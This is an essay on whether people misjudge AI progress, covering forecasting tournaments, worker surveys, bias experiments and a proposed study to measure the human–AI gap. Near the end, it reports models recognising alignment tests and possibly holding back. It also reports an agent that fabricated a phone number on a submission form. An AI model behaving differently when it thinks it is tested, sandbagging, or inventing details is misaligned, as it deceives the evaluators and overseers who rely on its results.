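For *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's answers to questions, along with its explanations, and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was.

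The experiment used short questions, so it can't explain why METR's programmers misjudged their speed. Its result is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot about law or medicine and can't check the answer.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Researchers can test whether people underestimate AI progress by recording forecasts and later comparing them with what happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities these forecasters assigned to four outcomes that have since happened.

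| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to something that then happens, but four such forecasts are stronger evidence of misjudgment than one. All four outcomes together can't be more likely than the least likely one, so someone who held the superforecasters' views would have given the full set at most a 2.3% chance, and someone who held the experts' views at most 8.6%.

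The same participants overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. A general tendency to underestimate new technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI.

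The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is weak evidence of five years' progress in a few weeks, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

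A later wave of the survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

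The panel also predicted when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, with median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after Mythos Preview, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026. Superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts did in 2022 but predict faster progress on this question, so a group's past errors are a poor guide to its future ones.

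Ajeya Cotra sharply raised her forecast of AI progress within weeks of making it. On January 14, when the record 50% time horizon was about five hours, she forecast that the best at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, and her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

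To grow from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, the horizon would have to double about every 3.3 months, slightly faster than the usual estimate of four. Cotra knew that the 12-hour figure was very noisy and put more weight on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, though it had solved only four reliably and the rest at least once. She also doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the horizon at the end of the year. If she's right, nobody will be able to score either forecast properly.

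Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each) was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027.

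Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. These are a survey's median forecasts of test scores at the end of that year. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, except the one for SWE-bench Verified, which comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Test | Median forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
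| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

The forecasters were about right on one of the four outcomes, too low on two and too high on the other. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, then later raised the figure to include a system that chose among ten attempts at each task.

### Forecasts that were too fast

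Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made specific predictions that two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, later graded. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development predicted for two years after publication would take about three. By July 2026, a preliminary look at newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

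Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The result for time horizons depends on which curve is used, because the original graph contained a mistake. Progress was at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but 104% of the pace of the curve the model should have produced. The authors also assessed their own predictions, and a different way of averaging the results puts progress in 2025 at 75% of the predicted pace instead of 65%.

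After this slow start, *AI 2027* moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Less than a year later, Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, brought his median date for a superhuman AI researcher forward from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. His biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which, if correct, would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Zvi thinks 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

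Alarming forecasts about AI will be hard to grade unless they include numbers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people. Six months without such a disaster wouldn't show that he was wrong, because "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

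Well-known public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of the five predictions it has settled as correct. The other four all predicted faster progress than occurred: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct prediction was the olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The site is unsigned and deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

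Todd judges the heads of AI companies less harshly. He says you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18. Both judgments can be right, since a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the Ledger but only a little too optimistic by Todd's standard.

Before ChatGPT, forecasters may also have overestimated how fast AI would progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of this bias.

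### Robin Hanson's survey of AI researchers

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers what share of the distance to human ability their own field had covered in the previous 20 years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson estimated 5% to 10% for his old field, probabilistic reasoning. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language. Most of the replies tabulated in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) are 10% or less.

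If a field covers 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years at the same pace. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

Cardie's figure implied that language would need another 80 years from 2013, but ChatGPT appeared nine years later. The answers about robots have proved more accurate. In 2014, Aaron Dollar estimated progress in robotic grasping at less than 1%, and robots still fail at most household tasks.

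Hanson's calculation assumed a constant pace, but the replies contained hints that it was changing. No one who answered in 2012 or 2013 reported acceleration, but four people who answered later did, including Henry Kautz, who answered about language in 2016. Two others reported a slowdown.

Hanson's sample was also only about 15 experts, whom he asked informally, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. Extrapolating from their answers gives 372 years to human-level AI, while a larger and more systematic survey gives 36. Grace (2015) noted in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers asked for a date said 30 or 40 years, which is hard to reconcile with having covered a tenth of the distance in 20 years. Hanson may have asked people who worked in slow fields or were hard to impress.

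### Underestimating exponential growth

Suppose AI can handle one-hour tasks today, two-hour tasks in four months and four-hour tasks in eight. Someone who assumes that it will keep gaining two hours every four months expects it to handle ten-hour tasks 20 months from now. If the length keeps doubling, it will handle 32-hour tasks by then.

People make this mistake in other areas too. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially, and most guesses were far too low.

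Todd says he made a version of this mistake in his own forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same step would take a model from 40% to roughly 58%, or from 90% to about 95%. Anyone who judges progress by percentage points will therefore see almost none at first, then a sudden leap, then a plateau, even if the model improves steadily.

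The forecasting tournament partly supports this explanation. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. But they also did no better than a rule that assumed no change, because many questions concerned things that barely moved. Todd's other reason is specific to AI. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was sensible given the uncertainty, but progress was faster than he forecast.

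### The AI effect

Once a machine can do something, people may stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect, and people often sum it up with a remark attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Many people thought a computer would need real intelligence to beat the world champion, but after one did, they described its play as calculation.

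Sometimes people are right to change their minds about what a task requires after a machine masters it. Many had expected a machine that could win at chess to be generally clever, but chess programs could do nothing else, so people learned that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence.

Researchers have to fix the definition in advance to separate the AI effect from honest learning. Hanson did this by asking about each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier, though he was worried that people would look back and pick the areas that had gone well. Boi Faltings and Kautz both told him that machines had long ago surpassed people at solving constraint problems, such as timetabling. At least these two experts still gave machines credit for a solved problem, but their replies are not evidence of what the public thinks.

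The Forecasting Research Institute takes a similar precaution in its question about artificial general intelligence, which compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025 so that the human standard can't rise. But the question resolves when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that such a system exists, and panellists could still become harder to impress.

### When people know a machine did the work

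Researchers can test for prejudice against AI by showing people identical work with different labels. Matan Rubin and colleagues did so in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a person. Participants rated those replies as more empathic and supportive than the rest.

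Readers who rate a sympathetic message lower when it is labelled as AI-written may not be making a mistake. Sympathy is worth more from someone who cares, so the label is relevant. Rating code or an advertisement lower because of who wrote it would be a clearer mistake.

By contrast, Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023) that people rated advertising copy more highly when they learned that human experts had produced it, but didn't rate it lower when they learned that AI had. Favoring human work and marking down AI work would both make AI look worse in a direct comparison, which is why GDPval's graders judge work without knowing who did it. The effect probably also varies with the kind of work, so neither study shows that people undervalue AI's work in general.

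### Old models and small samples

Many people judge AI by a model they tried long ago. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, if a model got half the questions right on a benchmark like the earlier example, its successor a year later would get about 94% right.

Free users can have a similar problem if they get a weaker model or less thinking time, which made a large difference to Grok on the eye charts. The public's slower forecasts fit this explanation, but the public differs from experts in many other ways. A fair test would randomly give people an old or a current model, then ask them what AI can do.

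Someone who uses every new model can still miss an improvement. Suppose the error rate halves from 10% to 5%, and a user tries each model 20 times. On average, the old model will make two errors and the new one will make one. If errors are independent, there is about a 39% chance that the user sees at least as many errors from the new model as from the old one.

In about 17% of cases, the user sees more errors from the new model. If a million people made the comparison, about 170,000 would have real evidence that the new model was worse, and they might be the most likely to post about it. With 200 tries on each model instead of 20, the 39% falls to under 4%.

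When a new model halves the error rate, some users who try only a small sample of tasks will see a much smaller drop, and others a much larger one. People can therefore disagree about the model without anyone being in denial.

### Which groups err, and about what

Most groups have underestimated AI progress on test scores. In Todd's scoring of forecasts for the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, but its error was smaller than that of most people who thought it absurd.

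Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate, except those of AI companies' revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. So far, AI's test results and sales have risen rapidly while the wider economy has changed little, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to the idea that AI is a fad.

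The record probably makes underestimation look more common than it is, because we can often detect it sooner. If someone forecasts a best score of 14% by the end of 2026 and a model reaches 33% in 2025, the forecast has already failed. If they had forecast 60% instead, nobody could be sure that was too high until the end of 2026. Cotra could see by February that her forecast for December was too low, but an overestimate would have taken longer to detect. The survey for 2025 avoids this problem because all its forecasts shared a deadline that had passed. The errors in that survey were smaller and went in both directions.

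There is much less evidence about how people judge AI's current usefulness than about their forecasts. In METR's trial, programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, but there were only 16 of them, and they used early-2025 tools. Lawyers, doctors and teachers may overestimate AI's help by more or less than that, or underestimate it.

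## Observations that would tell a real narrowing from a biased impression

The gap may be narrowing across most cognitive work, only on verifiable tasks, or hardly at all. In each case, people may rate AI too high, about right, or too low. Several views from the debate fit into this three-by-three grid, and invented examples fill the other cells.

| | People rate AI too high | People are about right | People rate AI too low |
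|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing broadly | Investors expect in one year what takes three | Most people expect roughly the changes that come | Rosenberg's view of the public |
| Narrowing only on verifiable tasks | Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the AI community | Employers hand over coding and keep the planning | People who last tried AI in 2023 don't believe it can code |
| Hardly narrowing | Close to Marcus's view of investors | Most people see new models as minor updates | People doubt that AI can do things it has done for years |

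A claim about what "people" think of AI has to specify which people. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer argues that writers with large audiences are overwhelmingly credulous about AI, while Mounk says the press dismisses it. They may be reading different articles. Asking readers outside the dispute to rate a random sample of articles as credulous or dismissive would show who is closer to the truth.

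An opinion survey alone can't place us in the grid. Suppose lawyers tell a pollster that AI can do 60 of 100 typical legal tasks acceptably. They are right if it can do 60, too optimistic if it can do 40 and too pessimistic if it can do 80, but the poll result is the same in all three cases.

Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish a real narrowing from a biased impression. They don't measure anyone's beliefs, and a rise on a coding test is equally likely whether the gap is narrowing broadly or only on verifiable tasks. We need both benchmark scores and measurements of people's beliefs, about the same tasks and in the same units.

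### What each possibility predicts

These observations help to show how the gap is changing.

| Observation | Narrowing broadly | Only on verifiable tasks | Hardly narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on fresh, unpublished tasks | Rises on every kind of task | Rises where software can check the answer | Rises on published tests but not on fresh ones |
| Success on a fixed random sample of real work, repeated each quarter | Rises across the sample | Rises only on the checkable part | Stays flat |
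| Share of machine work accepted without correction | Approaches the share for human work | Rises for code and calculations, stalls elsewhere | Stays far below the share for human work |
| Cost at equal quality, including checking | Falls below the human cost in most work | Falls below it only where checking is cheap | Stays above it |

Other observations show whether people judge AI correctly.

| Observation | Rated too high | About right | Rated too low |
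|---|---|---|---|
| The same work graded blind and with a true label | Marks rise when graders learn AI did it | Marks stay the same | Marks fall |
| Forecasts registered in advance, with one deadline | Most outcomes fall short | Outcomes miss equally in both directions | Most outcomes exceed the forecast |
| Estimates of AI's success on a sample of work | Above the measured rate | Close to it | Below it |

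Questions about future events make good fresh tasks because no model can have seen the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes results from the forecasting site Metaculus, which scores people and machines on the same questions. In May 2026, AI was approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but was still far behind its professional forecasters. However, anyone can eventually check a forecast, so even if AI beat the professionals, we wouldn't know whether the gap is also narrowing on work that is harder to check.

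In software, how much the gap seems to have narrowed depends heavily on the standard of success. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI has completed programming tasks that would take people months or years, including some with no solution online. This is strong evidence against the view that the gap is hardly narrowing. But METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

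Cost figures can mislead too. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded after one avoidable human intervention. Building and submitting the app cost $25, but the agent spent about $975 more on checking whether Apple had approved it. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to check, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Even the $25 didn't buy work as good as a careful developer's, because the app had a sound switch that did nothing.

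### A large survey of workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring AI on a broad sample of real work. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-5 turned the descriptions into specific assignments, 41 models wrote responses, and people with experience in the occupation rated the responses from 1 to 9. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had done the work. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the response without edits.

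The study includes more than 60,000 ratings on 6,648 tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' acceptance rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most kinds of job. Since few of these tasks have answers that software can check, these gains are evidence that the gap is narrowing broadly.

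The study isn't conclusive because it includes no human work for comparison. Raters accepted 70% of the machines' work, which would leave machines far behind if the same raters would accept 95% of people's work, but nearly caught up if they would accept only 75%.

The task selection also favours AI. The study used GPT-4 to filter the list, keeping only the roughly 63% of tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. Each assignment was about 150 words long and, like those in GDPval, included all the necessary information. The study left out work that requires opening files or going back and forth with other people.

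The results also show why success rates are a better measure here than time horizons. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's four months. But doubling the length of these tasks lowers the acceptance rate by only about two percentage points, compared with about eight on METR's tasks. Time horizons can therefore double quickly while the acceptance rate rises by only eight to ten percentage points a year, the figure Mertens and colleagues prefer.

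### A study that would measure the gap

A better study would compare people and machines on the same randomly chosen work. Researchers would pick occupations at random from all those done mainly at a computer, with larger occupations more likely to be picked. They would then message workers at random moments and collect whatever task each was doing, along with the brief, files and emails. They would keep tasks that were vague or hard to grade. They would also collect equal numbers of tasks that software could and couldn't check, and report the two kinds separately. Some employers would refuse because of confidentiality, so the researchers would also have to report how many did.

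For each task, the researchers would pay someone else with at least two years' experience in the job to do it without AI, at the market rate plus a bonus for acceptable work. The AI would get the same brief, ordinary software and internet access. Both could question someone who knew what the client wanted, and both would have twice as long as the original worker took. Running the AI couldn't cost more than the person was paid. The AI would attempt each task three times because, as Burnell and colleagues warn, results can vary widely between attempts at a complex task.

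Two people from the same occupation would grade each result without knowing who produced it, after an editor had removed obvious clues. Each would say whether they would use the result as it is, and another grader would settle any disagreement. Finally, the graders would guess whether a person or a machine did the work. If they guessed much better than chance, the blinding would have failed.

The researchers would need two sets of tasks:

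- **A frozen set** of about 360 tasks, which they keep secret and give to the leading models every quarter. A change in the score can't come from a change in the tasks, but leaks may gradually spoil the set.
- **A renewed set** of 300 new tasks each quarter. Leaks are much less of a problem, but the work may change. If offices automate their easy tasks, the remaining ones get harder, and a better model may score no higher than its predecessor.

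Running one old model on every renewed set would reveal such a change in difficulty. An open-weight model would be best, because no company could withdraw it.

### How many tasks the study needs

Suppose last year's model succeeds on 60% of tasks and this year's on 70%. We want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. If each model gets its own tasks, the number for each is:

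n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The 0.65 is the average of the two success rates. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 tasks for each model.

The tasks have to be independent, so three attempts at one task don't count as three. Verdicts from the same grader aren't fully independent either, because some graders are stricter than others. If each grader judged five tasks and the correlation between verdicts from the same grader was 0.2, the study would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many tasks, or about 640 for each model.

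The frozen set can be smaller because both models do the same tasks. If the new model alone succeeds on 16% of the tasks and the old model alone succeeds on 6%, about 170 tasks are enough. A set of 360 therefore allows a separate comparison for each kind of task.

Measuring the gap takes more tasks than measuring the machine's improvement, because the human score is uncertain too. If people succeed on 80% of tasks in both years, detecting a ten-point fall in the gap requires roughly 600 tasks of each kind a year. The renewed set provides that many, with 150 of each kind every quarter. If a grader's verdicts are correlated, even more tasks would be needed, so each grader should judge as few as possible.

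With 600 tasks of each kind a year, the 95% margin of error on the change in the gap is about seven points. The researchers could therefore publish this rule before they start:

| Fall in the gap over a year | Verdict |
|---|---|
| More than 7 points | Narrowing |
| 3 to 7 points | Undecided |
| Less than 3 points | Hardly narrowing |

If the gap falls by less than three points, it counts as "hardly narrowing" because the margin of error then excludes a fall of ten. If the gap narrows on both checkable tasks and the others, it is narrowing broadly. If it narrows on checkable tasks but hardly at all on the others, the tests-only view is right. The rule stops working once machines come within a few points of people, and graders would then need a higher standard than "usable".

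The test would be expensive but affordable. If a task takes three hours and skilled people earn $75 an hour, the year's 1,200 new tasks would cost $270,000 in wages. Having two graders spend 20 minutes on each of the four results per task would add $240,000 at the same rate. These figures exclude the cost of the models, the frozen set and the staff.

People would be more likely to accept the result if both camps had agreed to the rule beforehand. The camps have worked together before, on Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which writers of the *AI 2027* scenario and Narayanan and Kapoor set out their different expectations.

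### A test of the denial explanation

One sign of denial, as opposed to ordinary disagreement, would be that people with more to lose from AI respond less to evidence of its ability than people who started with the same beliefs and know as much about it.

Researchers could test this on accountants. Each accountant would estimate how many of 100 typical accounting tasks a particular AI system could do acceptably, and say how sure they were. The researchers would quiz them on their knowledge of AI and ask about their income, training and professional pride to measure their personal stake. The accountants would then grade 20 pieces of the system's work mixed with human work, all unlabeled. After grading, they would learn which pieces were the system's and make a new estimate.

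Suppose an accountant first estimates that an AI system succeeds on 30% of tasks, and is as confident as if she had already seen it succeed on six of 20. She then approves 14 of its 20 pieces of work. Counting both sets equally, she has 20 successes in 40, so her estimate should rise to 50%. If it rises only to 40%, she has made half the expected change.

If accountants are in denial, this fraction should be smaller among those with more at stake, and only when the news is unwelcome. To test the second prediction, half of the accountants, chosen at random, would judge a system that does badly. Someone who barely responds to either result is stubborn or distrusts the study. Repeating the exercise with legal work, where accountants have less at stake, would provide a further check.

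The study would need about 194 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly weak correlation of −0.2 between stake and response. Meier and colleagues had 13 in their study of risk denial. Even a clear correlation wouldn't prove denial, because people with more at stake may differ in ways the quiz doesn't measure.

If scepticism is reasoned, accountants with a large stake should change their estimates as much as others with the same prior beliefs. If they change them less, they should give a reason the researchers can test, such as that the tasks were too tidy, and then change their estimates after seeing tasks from their own office. The best evidence would be how accurately everyone predicts the system's success on another 20 tasks, with a prize for the closest answers. If the people who had changed their minds least predicted best, they probably knew something the others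 didn't.

Sceptics can also say beforehand what would change their minds. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People may disagree about whether an assistant meets that standard, but a person in denial would be unlikely to offer such a test.

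Enthusiasts should take the same test with the predictions reversed. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying he is "basically 70 to 80% there" on artificial general intelligence. Brockman has money at stake, while Marcus, who calls the models "deeply flawed imitators" in the same article, has a reputation to protect. If interests distort enthusiasts' judgement, then shareholders, AI company staff and writers known for bold predictions should respond fully to a machine's successes and too little to its failures.

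### How far an observation should move someone

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each observation should change our beliefs. These probabilities, invented for illustration, are how likely each observation would be if each account of the gap were true.

| Observation | Narrowing broadly | Only on verifiable tasks | Hardly narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise sharply on a fresh coding test | 90% | 90% | 20% |
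| The gap narrows on real work that software can't check | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Most people say AI is advancing too quickly | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If you start with equal confidence in all three accounts, the probabilities after the coding test are 45%, 45% and 10%. The test makes the third account much less likely but doesn't distinguish between the first two. After the result on real work, the probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. The poll result doesn't change these probabilities, because it is equally likely under all three accounts.

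A sceptic might start at 10%, 60% and 30%. The first two observations would bring her to 39%, 58% and 3%. She would have responded to the evidence as she should, almost quadrupling her probability that the gap is narrowing broadly. An enthusiast might still accuse her of denial, because she would think the gap is probably narrowing only on verifiable tasks. If a second, independent study of real work found the same thing as the first, her probability of a broad narrowing would rise to 72%.

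She would be in denial if she kept changing the likelihoods after seeing the results, for example by deciding that the success on real work had been likely all along. Writing the likelihoods down beforehand would prevent this.

### Bets and forecasts already running

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a public bet in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI. He wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

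- follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from an ordinary description
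- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so we can't infer from the odds that he is confident.

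Judges acceptable to both men will decide. They can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built the system, provided that building it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they may not use ten completely separate systems.

The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but those odds are too old to be much use now.

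Brundage can miss only two tasks, so for him to win, AI must produce at least one of the Pulitzer-calibre book, the Oscar-calibre screenplay and the Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI did only the other seven tasks, Marcus would win even though the gap had narrowed a great deal. The bet therefore tests Brundage's confidence better than it tests whether the gap is narrowing. The judges should also read the books and screenplays blind, alongside human ones.

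Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are easier to interpret because she gave a probability for each task. In January she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five that she gave about 20%. She checked them in August in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and it had probably made a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could produce a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, because it had settled more than a dozen open questions but might not be able to write up the results well enough. She had seen no sign of AI organising a 100-guest wedding.

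Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities imply five milestones by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly, and she had counted three or four. Two AI models also helped her score the list, and she admits she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

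Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses tasks from the writer's own work. He gives AI a 10% chance of replicating an interactive economic model on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. For analysing data and writing a publishable article about it, he gives 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by about the end of 2028. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, but he knows when he is judging AI output, which could bias his assessment.

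### Obstacles

Graders can disagree because they apply different standards. When Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days. Critics compared the compiler with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a test measures, which would have separated the question of speed from the question of quality.

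Even graders who apply the same standard make mistakes, which make improvement harder to detect. If they misjudge 10% of good work and 10% of bad work, true success rates of 60% and 70% would be measured as 58% and 66%. The study would then need about 580 tasks for each model instead of 356.

**Models that recognise tests** may behave differently in them. A November 2026 study published by METR covered 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test, because success shows ability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. But a failure could mean that the model held back. Success rates could also overstate performance at work if models try harder in tests.

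The rules of a test can also change how an agent behaves. The app-building agent was told that avoidable requests for help would count against it. It made up a phone number for Apple's form, and the researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this. Tasks from real offices, with their original files, should look less like tests, though graders would still have to check for made-up details like this.

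Outsiders also can't check much of the best evidence from AI companies, such as OpenAI's record of its agents' work. A company could let an independent auditor choose tasks at random from its records and regrade them. It could also commit to publishing the same figures every quarter, so that it couldn't quietly drop a bad one. Researchers, in turn, usually have to send their secret tasks to a company's servers to test its model, and trust its promise not to train on them.
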